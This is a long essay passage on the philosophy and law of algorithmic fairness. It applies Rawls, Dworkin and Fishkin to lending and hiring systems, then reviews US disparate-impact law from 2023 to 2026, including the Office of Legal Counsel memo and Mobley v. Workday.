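Worst-group methods rely on accuracy as a proxy for Rawls's primary goods, such as income and opportunities. Accuracy is not on his list, and it works as a proxy only under certain conditions.

These methods work as intended only if an error is bad for the person it concerns, which is nearly always true in medicine. But when a parole board uses a risk score, as Thomsen points out, a mistakenly low score helps the prisoner who gets it. A group with many such errors may be better off than a group whose scores are all correct. A method meant to protect that group could instead keep more of its members in prison if it counts mistakenly low and mistakenly high scores alike.

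Protecting the group with the most errors satisfies the difference principle only if that group is also the worst off. Suppose that in the three models group 1 is poor and group 2 is well paid, and that each error costs its victim 3,000. Moving from X to Z then costs the average poor person 210 and gains the average well-paid person 120. Worst-group protection favors this move, but it violates the difference principle. Hashimoto and colleagues' method is especially prone to this problem because it selects people by their high losses, without using any other information about them. Those people may be speakers of a minority dialect or rich people with unusual tastes.

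Even when the groups match, equal errors can harm one group more than another. A wrongly refused loan may delay one family's holiday and cause another to lose its home. Thomsen concludes that developers should weigh errors by the harm they do, which will often mean treating groups differently. In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues also start from the utility each group gets from a program. They observe that equality constraints often reduce that utility even for the least advantaged group. Both approaches come closer to Rawls's concerns than raw error rates do, but they require information about people's lives that the developer of a single program seldom has.

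A program can make no errors and still leave the worst off where they were, as a perfect strength test would in the warrior society. Rigobon's model assumes that Rawls's prior principles, equal liberties and fair opportunity, already hold, but he acknowledges that systemic inequality suggests they may not.

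## Whether a single decision system should compensate for disadvantage

Suppose a bank's program accurately estimates that Maya has a 70 per cent chance of repaying a loan. She left a bad school at sixteen and has had casual jobs ever since. The bank breaks even at 82 per cent, the figure in Hardt and colleagues' lending example. If it earns 1,000 on each repaid loan, it therefore loses about 4,560 on each default, and lending to people with Maya's chance of repaying costs it about 670 per loan on average. With better schooling, she might have reached 82 per cent. Should the bank lend to her anyway?

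### Reasons to leave it to other institutions

Rawls and Dworkin both seem to excuse the bank from compensating Maya for her disadvantage. Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society, and he denied that they settle what any particular person should receive. Dworkin would help Maya through taxes and benefits modelled on insurance, in which a lender plays no part.

The bank also sees the applicant at only one point in her life. Her file does not show whether she left school to support her family or because she was bored, or how much help she has had since. If a college, an employer and a bank all adjust for her disadvantaged childhood, she gets help three times, while her brother, who grew up with her but never applies for anything, gets none. Compensation through the tax system could reach both of them.

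The loan might even harm her. Three in ten borrowers like Maya default and end up with a debt and a worse credit record. The bank would probably pass its losses on to other customers, some of them poorer than she is. If the government could instead pay the bank 670 for each such loan, Maya would get her money and taxpayers would share the cost. Dworkin's objection to charging a few law students double to fund scholarships would then apply here too.

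### When the help never comes

All of this assumes that other institutions do their part, and often they don't. Narayanan notes that redistributive policies remain broadly unpopular in the United States. The government should have given Maya a better school, but recognizing this doesn't get her a loan. Rawls says little about what a selector should do in a society like hers. Dworkin thought a law school was permitted to try to reduce racial inequality without waiting for the legislature, but not that anyone had a right to its help.

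Some decision systems are also so widespread that they resemble institutions. A hiring program that most large employers share can determine whether someone has a career, although it does not affect people from birth as Rawls's basic structure does. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, points out that a woman rejected by one biased employer can easily find work with others, but not if nearly all of them reject her. Hinsch denies that the lone employer's bias is discrimination. On Dworkin's view that goes too far, because contempt wrongs an applicant even if she gets a better job the next day. But the harm does grow with the number of biased employers.

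Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks describes this more exactly. As Jain and colleagues explain it, a bottleneck is *severe* if it affects many people and opportunities and if failing it rules a person out rather than merely counting against her. The warrior test is as severe as a test can be. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck needs loosening even when it is *legitimate*, meaning that it has a good justification.

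Sharing a model can make a good applicant far more likely to be rejected by every employer. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all use one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 30 per cent. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would find no difference. Real employers' mistakes fall between these two cases, since they all read the same CV.

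According to Jain and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies were using the same résumé-screening service by 2023. Those companies may still reject different people, because clients of one service may set different criteria. A regulator could check how much the rejections overlap by collecting them from a whole sector, which no single firm can do because it cannot see its competitors' decisions.

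As a remedy, Jain and colleagues propose that different people should get through different employers' systems. They consider variety in models, criteria, procedures and the organisations that decide, and conclude that each kind is valuable only if it produces this result. Ten different programs that all reject people with gaps in their employment would still shut out everyone who stopped work to care for a child. A single program could do better by choosing partly at random among applicants it can't confidently tell apart. Employers have their own reason to want variety, because if they all rank applicants in the same order, they compete for the same few people.

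This remedy works well for someone whom a model misjudges. It helps Maya less, and it doesn't help a starved boy in the warrior society, who would fail ten different accurate tests of strength. Fishkin would offer him other careers, but the designer of a strength test can't create those.

### Keeping the prediction separate from the decision

If a system should sometimes compensate for disadvantage, its designers must decide which part of it should do so. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the prediction task, which estimates something about a person, from the decision task, which determines what she gets. Its example is an employment agency that allocates training based on predictions of who will stay unemployed.

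Suppose the agency has 80 training places for 100 men and 100 women. Because local employers discriminate, 50 of the women and 30 of the men will still be out of work in six months unless they get training. An accurate program identifies those 80 people, and the agency gives them the places. If the agency requires statistical parity, the program has to pick 40 men and 40 women, so ten men who would have found work anyway get places that ten women need. The agency can then no longer see in the program's selections the effect of the discrimination it was supposed to correct.

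Kuppler and colleagues conclude that a prediction should describe the world as it is, including its injustices, and that the rule for allocating places should correct for them. Agencies can then use the same forecast with different rules. One might help whoever is worst off, another might bring everybody up to a minimum, and a third might reward past contributions. In Maya's case, the bank would leave her score at 70 per cent and decide openly whether to lend at 70. Raising her score to 82 would produce the same loan but conceal its cost, and might lead someone to rely on a false number.

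Kuppler and colleagues also argue that the common measures of fairness fit only allocation by desert or responsibility. The training example supports this for statistical parity but not for equalised odds. If the program finds 80 per cent of the men who need training and only 60 per cent of the women who do, it violates equalised odds, and an agency that allocates by need should care about the gap.

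They object to equalised odds because it lets mistakes be more common among people who will stay unemployed than among people who won't. They would prefer everyone to have the same chance of a mistaken prediction. But an unneeded course wastes a few weeks, while missing a needed one may mean months without work, so the agency has good reason to assign more unneeded courses in order to miss fewer needed ones.

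The separation also depends on someone doing the second task. Kuppler and colleagues refer to "a (hopefully) benevolent decision-maker" who uses the accurate forecast to correct injustice. A bank that has an accurate score but no rule for correcting injustice will turn Maya down.

### Measuring the distance from a just world

Researchers often describe a fair world as one in which some statistic is equal across groups, measure how far a program falls short of that standard, and then change the program to close the gap. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton call this a small-scale version of *ideal theory*. Rawls's theory is the best-known large-scale version. He worked out principles for a society in which nearly everyone does what justice requires, and used them to judge how unjust existing societies are.

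Making the actual world more like the ideal one in a single respect can make it worse. An ideally just society might ignore race, but that does not mean a school should ignore it now.

Fazelpour and Lipton give an example from an earlier study of computer science graduate admissions by Lipton and two other researchers. The study's program had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender. It learned to guess gender from applicants' research interests and gave an advantage to fields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction. This closed the overall gap in admission rates, but it penalised women applying in fields with few women, such as machine learning, because their applications looked like men's.

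Gaps between groups can also have different causes. Asian students are over-represented in American universities compared with white students, despite discrimination against them, while black students are under-represented partly because of discrimination. A rule that treats any departure from parity as unfair would require a correction in both cases. Fazelpour and Lipton want decision-makers to find out what caused a gap, who is responsible for repairing it, and what a proposed repair would do over time.

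This is sensible advice, and it helps the bank see that the school is mainly responsible in Maya's case. But it doesn't cover what the bank should do if the school never improves. Base rates can also differ without any injustice, so Fazelpour and Lipton are too quick to treat the impossibility theorem as proof that the world is not ideal.

Comparing groups misses some injustices. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner without reading the files acts unjustly but treats all groups alike. For such cases, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, propose testing both how close the outcome is to a just distribution among individuals and whether the shortfalls affect one group more than another. In their view, the usual fairness measures belong only to the second test.

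They illustrate the difference with a teacher whose students all deserve a B. The teacher gives members of a small minority a C and everyone else a B. Most students have the right mark, so the result may pass the first test, but it fails the second. The opposite happens when a bank clerk decides each loan by tossing a coin. No group does worse than another, but the loans go to people regardless of whether they can repay them.

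A similar point applies to Rawls's difference principle. Suppose six workers earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. Swapping them between jobs does not change the lowest wage. But if one group holds the three worst-paid jobs, and its members are as talented and motivated as the others, the jobs are unfairly distributed, and we would miss this by looking only at the lowest wage. Hertweck and colleagues point out that Rawls addresses this by giving fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle.

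Their scheme explains why a program can pass a fairness audit and still be unjust. It cannot settle Maya's case until someone specifies what a just distribution would give her. Refusing her a loan is no departure from justice if loans should go to people who are likely to repay, but it is a large one if they should go to people who would have been likely to repay after a decent education.

### A fair procedure with an unjust result

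Hinsch applies separate tests to the procedure and to its results. A procedure is fair if it has a legitimate purpose and satisfies predictive parity for both acceptances and rejections, meaning that its predictions are equally reliable for every group. Distributive justice also requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate to what the system achieves, and that the combined burdens of all such systems be compatible with a just distribution in society.

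People who move house often, for example, may get low credit ratings. A well-paid professional can usually cope with that, but it may do lasting damage to someone on a low income. The rating can be equally reliable for both and still impose an unreasonable burden on the poorer person. Hinsch thinks philosophy cannot determine how heavy a burden is too heavy, and leaves that to a fair political process. On this view, the bank has treated Maya fairly, but its refusal may still be unjust if the harm to her is much greater than the loss it prevents.

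Hinsch's case for predictive parity starts from what the decision-maker knows. A bank knows its prediction when it decides, but not who will repay, so the error rate among people who will repay is not the best guide to any one applicant. Similarly, an airline passenger knows that he is not carrying a bomb, but the security staff can't act on that because they don't know it.

That shows what the staff should believe about the passenger, but not how often a rule may send innocent people to be searched. A harmless man whom the staff search on every flight has a reasonable complaint about the rule. Hinsch also calls equal predictive values an "indisputable" requirement, but Hedden's coin predictions violate it without being unfair to anyone. Hinsch's more useful point is that a firm can treat each applicant properly and still take part in an unjust arrangement.

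### Is it a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is fair?

Narayanan suggests that asking whether an algorithm is fair may be a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole organisation that makes the decisions. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than black defendants after judges began using risk scores to set bail. This gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient after getting the scores, while judges in racially mixed urban areas changed less. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the scoring tool alone would have missed the gap, because the scores themselves did not cause it.

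Some hiring tools may not work at all. Journalists tested Retorio, a program that assesses job applicants from videos, and found that the same video scored much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf behind the applicant. Many sellers of such tools advertise that they have passed audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its tools predict job performance. A program that scored applicants at random would pass a test of statistical parity. Employers also use these tools mostly to fill poorly paid jobs in shops and call centres, and an audit of one tool does not measure that pattern.

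Dutch officials used an automated system to accuse people of benefit fraud, often based on flawed data and without a chance to appeal. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. People accused this way need someone to listen to them and correct the record, which equal error rates would not have provided.

Narayanan's examples show that auditing a program is not enough, but they do not show that statistical comparison is a mistake. The Kentucky finding itself compares rates between groups, though it looks at what happened to defendants instead of their scores. Narayanan also accepts that public pressure over discrimination had some effect. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods.

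Another of Narayanan's cases raises the same question as Maya's loan. In 2016 Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and said it based the choice on cost and efficiency. In the cities concerned, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in an area that qualified. Narayanan thinks the result is unjust, but that the public should decide through democratic politics how far Amazon must go to remedy centuries of injustice. He may be right about who should settle the question, but until it is settled Amazon still has to decide where to offer the service.

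### Low offers and low standing

Relational egalitarians have a different complaint, that fairness measures cover only what people receive and leave out how they stand in relation to one another. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) makes the argument with a model of a job offer. If a candidate accepts a wage of *w*, she gains *w* − 1 and the firm gains 2 − *w*, so any wage between 1 and 2 is better for both than no deal.

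Suppose the firm and the candidate both believe nobody else would pay her more than 1.1. The firm offers 1.1, she accepts, and she gains 0.1 while the firm gains 0.9. Another candidate is just as good, but everyone believes she could get 1.9 elsewhere, so the firm offers 1.9 and she gains 0.9. The belief about the first candidate may be false, but she never finds out because she accepts the offer and doesn't look further. The firm can make her the lower offer without disliking her or thinking her less productive.

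If both women apply to the same firm, the difference violates Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people should be treated similarly. But if the firm offers 1.1 to everybody, it treats all groups and individuals equally, and the usual measures show nothing wrong. Fish and Stark conclude that measures of distribution cannot detect an unequal relationship.

The model supports the narrower conclusion that a measure of equality does not show how good the equal treatment is. A distributive principle can, such as Rawls's difference principle, which would count against the low wage if the lowest-paid could have more. Fish and Stark are right, though, to ask why the first candidate can't afford to refuse. A minimum wage, a union or published pay rates would help her more than any adjustment to the program that calculates the offer.

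Some programs affect people's standing without allocating anything. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) discusses systems that produce text and images. Earlier research found that image searches tended to present women as "smiling" or "beautiful" and men as "leaders" or "engineers". Developers commonly respond by trying to portray a group more accurately, for example by comparing the portrayal with surveys of the group's members.

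Engelmann and Susser object that groups change, that their members disagree about how to describe themselves, and that nobody has clear authority to settle the matter. An accurate picture can also help preserve a hierarchy. If nine in ten senior engineers in a country are men, a program that draws nine men for every woman is accurate, but girls may conclude that the job is not for them. Engelmann and Susser instead borrow a standard from the political theorist Nancy Fraser, which is whether people can take part in society as equals.

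It is hard to see how anyone could compensate a group for this kind of harm, since a government can't redistribute esteem through taxes. Rawls does take account of the problem, because he includes the social bases of self-respect among his primary goods. Arneson's example of girls who learn that high office is unladylike shows how a culture can limit ambition before anyone applies for a post. An audit of hiring would not count the women who never applied.

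### Insurance against a machine's mistakes

Dworkin's theory offers a way to compensate people without changing the decision that harmed them. The political philosopher Tom Parr has applied Dworkin's insurance argument to jobs lost to automation. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 supermarket workers know that machines will replace ten of them next year, but not which ten. Each of the ten will lose 40,000 before finding other work. Insurance against the full loss would cost each worker 400. If they would have bought this insurance, the government can collect 400 from each of them and pay the ten who lose their jobs. The supermarket may still install the machines, and it doesn't have to work out which cashier had the most disadvantaged background.

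The insurance argument can also be extended to wrongful rejection by a machine, though this extension is not Dworkin's or Parr's. Suppose that 1,000 qualified people look for work through a shared screening program, which wrongly shuts 20 of them out for a year. Each of the 20 loses 30,000, so full cover costs 600 a person. Many people would probably buy at least some cover, because one mistake in a shared program can make every employer reject the same person. If the program made more mistakes about one group, everybody would still pay the same premium under Dworkin's method, since nobody chose to belong to the group it misjudges.

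Claims would be hard to settle because an applicant would have to prove that she would have done the job well, and employers have no record of how rejected applicants would have performed. The insurer could instead pay anyone who has the right qualifications, has applied widely and has found nothing. But that is close to the cover against low earning power that Dworkin had already proposed, and it has the same unpleasant requirement that claimants show no employer wants them.

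Buyers would also ask whether they could reduce the risk more cheaply than they could insure against it. Suppose that human reviewers can check the program's rejections for 100,000 a year and catch half the mistakes, and that there are vacancies for the ten applicants they rescue. Each buyer would pay 100 for the review and 300 for insurance against the remaining mistakes, a total of 400 instead of 600 for insurance alone, so sensible buyers would insist on the review. Here, Dworkin's method supports changing the decision system itself, although he designed it to compensate people from outside the system.

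Who pays also matters, because if taxpayers fund the payouts, neither the seller of the program nor the employers that use it have much reason to improve it. Charging each employer according to its program's mistakes would give both a reason to do so. A regulator could estimate those mistakes by having employers try out a random sample of the people the program rejects.

None of this helps Maya, because the bank's program assessed her accurately. A system's users should correct its mistakes, but they have a weaker duty to pay for a disadvantage that it measures accurately and that they did not cause. Insurance could still pay for her loan. If 50 people in every 1,000 will be in her position, paying the bank 670 for each of them costs 33,500, or 33.50 a person. People who did not know which school they would attend might well agree to that, provided the benefit to the seven in ten who repay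 outweighs the harm to the three in ten who default.

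## Anti-discrimination law and automated hiring, 2023 to 2026

American law gives Maya no claim against the bank for her bad schooling, because schooling is not a trait that federal discrimination law protects. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability. A worker disadvantaged for one of those reasons can sometimes sue an employer that rejects her, but civil rights lawyers and the federal government now disagree sharply about when she should win.

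### One hiring screen, two kinds of claim

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply to a firm whose screening program does not receive anyone's race as an input. The program gives points for an unbroken work history, among other things. It rejects 150 people from A and 300 from B, so B's rejection rate is twice A's.

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait. To win on this ground, a rejected applicant from B would have to show that the firm chose the program, or kept the points for work history, in order to exclude people like her. She would lose if the firm had bought and used the program without that aim.

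*Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule burdens one group more without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the claim into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three steps.

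1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the gap. Here, she would point to the points for work history.
2. The firm must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the firm succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purposes with a smaller gap. Perhaps without the points for work history the program would pass 300 people from A and 250 from B, instead of 350 and 200, and the people it passed would do the job just as well.

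Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's pass rate is usually suspect if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. B's rate is 40 per cent and A's is 70, a ratio of 0.57. The alternative would raise the ratio to 0.83. (A program that rejected 5 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B would also reject B twice as often, but it would easily satisfy this rule, because its pass rates are 95 and 90 per cent.)

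Disparate impact law requires much less than Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. If B's applicants went to worse schools and an accurate test shows that they cannot do the job, the firm may reject them, just as the warrior society could have kept its strength test. The law is closer to Fishkin's formal-plus rule, which corrects a test's errors but does not compensate for the rest of the disadvantage. The law also does not require statistical parity, since a firm whose practice produces a gap only has to justify the practice.

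### The 2023 admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (June 2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had violated the guarantee of equal protection by considering applicants' race. The majority objected that the universities' racial categories, such as "Asian", were arbitrary and too broad, and that their programmes had no logical end point. It also reasoned that because places are limited, an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others.

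Dworkin had made a similar point after *Bakke*, but he concluded that universities could reserve places or count race as one factor, while the Court held that they could do neither. The Court did allow a university to consider an applicant's own account of how race had affected her life, if she connected it to something like her courage or determination. A program that adds points for a recorded race cannot consider such an account.

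The ruling concerned universities and did not address disparate impact in employment. But it strengthened the argument that the law should protect individuals from racial classification whatever its purpose, and the government soon applied that argument to hiring.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 memo

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. According to the order, as quoted in a Justice Department press release, disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.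 This is an overstatement, because a firm can defeat the claim by showing that its practice is related to the job. The order's title refers to formal equality of opportunity, not Rawls's fair equality of opportunity.

The more detailed argument came on June 9, 2026, from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission applied them. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that they are not. It holds that the EEOC's guidelines violate both Title VII and the Constitution, but that Title VII survives if courts use disparate impact only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. That conclusion is narrower than the one reported in Bloomberg Government's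 *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), which describes the memo as declaring disparate-impact liability itself unconstitutional.

The memo would change all three steps. An applicant would have to prove, with evidence specific to the practice, that it caused the gap. The firm would then need to show only a reasonable link between the practice and a valid business purpose, and the memo presumes that link for aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores. Any alternative would have to work just as well and cost no more. If the parties could reasonably disagree about its cost or effectiveness, the firm would win.

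In the example, the firm could say that an unbroken work history is a sensible sign of reliability without having to check whether people with gaps are less reliable. If dropping the points meant a few more interviews, the applicant would probably lose at the third step too.

The memo's best argument is about incentives and relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than the others. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results, so candidates who had earned promotion lost it because of the racial pattern in the scores. The memo argues that the government may not pressure employers into racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids it to practise itself. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so the pressure is widespread.

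The memo's complaint about paperwork is also fair. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact should validate it, and for one type of validation study the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation. A small firm could well find it easier to adjust its hiring numbers than to do the study.

But New Haven lost, because the Court held that an employer may not take race-based action to avoid a disparate-impact suit unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. Employers can therefore already be held liable for the overreaction that worries the Office of Legal Counsel. The Office replies in its memo that New Haven felt the pressure even though it faced no real liability. That is true, but clearer guidance on what counts as a justified test would also reduce that pressure.

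The memo's reading of older law is less persuasive. In *Griggs* the Court said that good intentions do not excuse procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for a group. The memo points out that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, so intentional discrimination was quite likely. But the Court did not base its decision on that history.

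The memo also takes the requirement that an alternative be "equally effective" partly from *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 5, 1989. The 1991 Act defines an alternative practice by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, a date Congress evidently chose because it was the day before *Wards Cove*. However, four justices had used wording similar to "equally effective" a year earlier.

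The emphasis on intent is the main difficulty for hiring software. A learning algorithm can give weight to employment gaps because they predicted something in old records, even if nobody at the firm or the vendor wanted to exclude group B. If disparate impact law serves only to expose hidden intent, it does little about an unintended disparity, even when the practice that causes it is useless.

The memo does not change the statute or bind the courts. Zheliabovskii notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) that workers can still bring disparate-impact suits. They do so without the EEOC's help, which can make it harder to get evidence from inside a company's software.

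### Burrows's defence of disparate impact

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, replied to the memo in September 2026 in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argues that the legal question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Her example is a trucking company that rejected women because of a test, although no evidence linked the test to driving trucks. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. The EEOC used disparate impact to win them a settlement in 2021.

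A case like this should also appeal to people who want hiring based on merit, since the test was keeping out good drivers. Burrows thinks the law is one of the few that give sellers of AI tools a reason to check that their products work. The National Women's Law Center (2026) similarly credits disparate-impact claims with making employers more rigorous about their selection criteria.

Burrows makes two direct replies to the memo. The first is that the law protects workers of every race, so it cannot force employers to favour some groups. This does not answer the memo's argument about incentives, which is that employers will watch their racial totals even though the law protects everyone. Her second reply, that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, is stronger, because an employer with evidence that its test predicts performance has a defence and does not need to adjust anything.

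That defence is less useful to a firm that cannot predict whether a court will accept its evidence. The sensible remedy would be a simpler standard of proof. Letting the firm win with any plausible claim about job performance would go much further, and would probably have allowed the trucking company to keep its test.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, rather than the employers he had applied to, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Mobley is a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and that every application failed.

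The federal court in northern California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. In April the EEOC, which Burrows then chaired, filed a brief supporting him. In July Judge Rita Lin issued the ruling that has shaped the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed.

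Lin also had to decide whether laws written for employers can apply to a software seller. She held that Workday was not an "employment agency", because Mobley had not shown that it recruited people for employers, but that it could be the employers' "agent" if, as he alleged, they had given it the job of rejecting applicants.

| Claim | Position after the rulings of June and July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed in July 2024 |
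| Mobley's disparate-impact claims about race and disability | Going ahead |
| Disparate impact on applicants over 40 | Going ahead, with others allowed to join |
| Claims under California law | Going ahead since June 2026 |
| Jill Hughes's claim about physical disability | Dismissed in March 2026, allowed again in June |
| FaithLinh Rowe's claim about bias against Asian Americans | Dismissed in June 2026 because she had not asked permission to add it |

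Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims partly because of the number and speed of the rejections. Some rejection emails came outside business hours and within an hour of Mobley's application. This timing suggests that a machine made the decisions, but not that the machine was biased, and one man's rejections can't show whether one group was rejected more often than another. The allegations were enough because a judge at that stage asks only whether they are plausible.

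In May 2025 Lin let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, and that its customers can turn these features off. Lin thought Workday's own description of the tool suggested otherwise. When Workday warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she replied that, if so, it was because Mobley had plausibly accused the company of discriminating on that scale.

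Jain and colleagues worry about this situation, in which many employers rely on one company and its mistakes affect the same applicant in one application after another. Separate suits against each employer would probably not have exposed it.

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job *applicants* bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts had held. Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. That would be a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against one of disparate impact. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an application listing someone's address, schools and past employers often reveals a good deal about race and age. Hughes, who has had cancer, argues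 that software can also infer illness from medical leave and gaps in employment.

The age claim is now especially important because the Office of Legal Counsel's memo expressly leaves age aside, so a court could accept everything in the memo about race and still let the age claim proceed. But the age law already gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does, since they can rely on any reasonable factor other than age.

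In June 2026 the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data from Workday's tests of its software for bias, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running log of the case. The applicants will therefore have to measure the gap themselves. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on June 22 Lin allowed the claims under California law because the applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in that state. The latest ruling in Law360's log, from July 2026, refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age question.

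After more than three years, the court has not decided whether Workday's tools reject older, black or disabled applicants more often than others, nor has it considered whether any such gap is justified or whether a fairer alternative exists. Workday can still ask the court to break up the group of older applicants once both sides have gathered their evidence.

### Correcting a model that may not see race

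If a court found an unjustified gap, someone would have to fix the software, and the rules on disparate treatment would limit how. In *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment*, Simons, Adams Bhatti and Weller (2021) use an imagined discrimination suit against Facebook to examine this problem. They argue that when a model predicts an outcome that is unevenly distributed between racial groups, using it to reduce racial inequality will often require deliberately taking race into account. If equal treatment means ignoring race, the law forbids this and so leaves in place models that add to existing disadvantage.

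The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race. So if the hiring program underrates group B, the employer can't correct this with bonus points like those Fishkin suggested for poor children. The same provision rules out the separate cutoffs that Hardt and colleagues proposed, at least for employment tests in the United States.

The developer could instead use race only while designing the program. It could build one version with the points for work history and one without, measure the gap each produces, and sell the better one, which would never receive an applicant's race. This method has good legal support. In *Ricci* the Court said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. But the memo says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter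 the racial balance. In the example, the new version passes 50 more people from B and 50 fewer from A, and a rejected applicant from A could argue that this was the purpose.

Whether she is right should depend on why the developer preferred the second version. If the points for work history did not predict performance, removing them corrected a mistake that happened to hurt B. Her complaint is much stronger if they did predict it and the developer removed them only to improve the totals. A developer can find out which is true only by checking the program against people's later performance, but lawyers might advise against this because it could reveal an unexplained racial gap.

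Simons and colleagues compare three policies. A government could keep requiring blindness to protected traits, let companies use those traits to reduce inequality in a few approved areas, or give institutions a duty to consider how they can make outcomes more equal. The third comes closest to making institutions take responsibility for disadvantage, as the Rawlsian college did when it hired Alice a tutor. Since 2023 it has also been the hardest to reconcile with American constitutional law, at least where it involves racial preferences.

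European Union law makes the problem somewhat easier. Its equality directives forbid indirect discrimination, even when it is unintended. This occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most hiring systems as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the training data for bias. It lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for that purpose, but only under strict conditions and when other data will not suffice. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems until December 2027 at the latest.

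### Which side Dworkin's distinction supports

Dworkin's distinction mostly supports Burrows. If job applicants, like law school applicants, have a right to treatment as equals, a firm cannot justify rejecting applicants from B just by saying that its program was not given their race. The firm must have a reason for using work history, and in deciding to use it must take their interests as seriously as anyone else's.

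The two conditions Dworkin set for admissions standards resemble the second and third steps of a disparate-impact case. He asked only whether a less harmful policy would produce roughly the same gain, which is more generous to applicants than the memo's demand for an alternative that works just as well. (He was judging a public law school by the good of the community, though, while a private firm usually has narrower aims.)

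The memo treats employment decisions based on customers' racial preferences as intentional discrimination, which is close to Dworkin's reason for rejecting the business case for excluding Sweatt. But the law firm in the earlier example uses a program that predicts fees in a city where clients avoid black lawyers. If the partners do not know why black applicants score low, they could tell a court that fees are plainly a valid business concern. They might well win under the memo's standard, though by Dworkin's reasoning they should lose.

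A court need not follow Dworkin even if it is convinced by his moral argument. Title VII protects "any individual" from discrimination because of race, and a judge can accept that Bakke's rejection expressed no contempt and still read such words as protecting someone in his position. There is also a practical case for a strict rule against racial classification, since judges may be bad at telling a benign purpose from a respectable-sounding excuse like President Lowell's. Dworkin thought judges should read the Constitution's broad clauses as moral principles, so he would have wanted them to ask what equal concern requires. But he also held that an interpretation must fit past decisions, and his view fits the Supreme Court's recent decisions on race badly.
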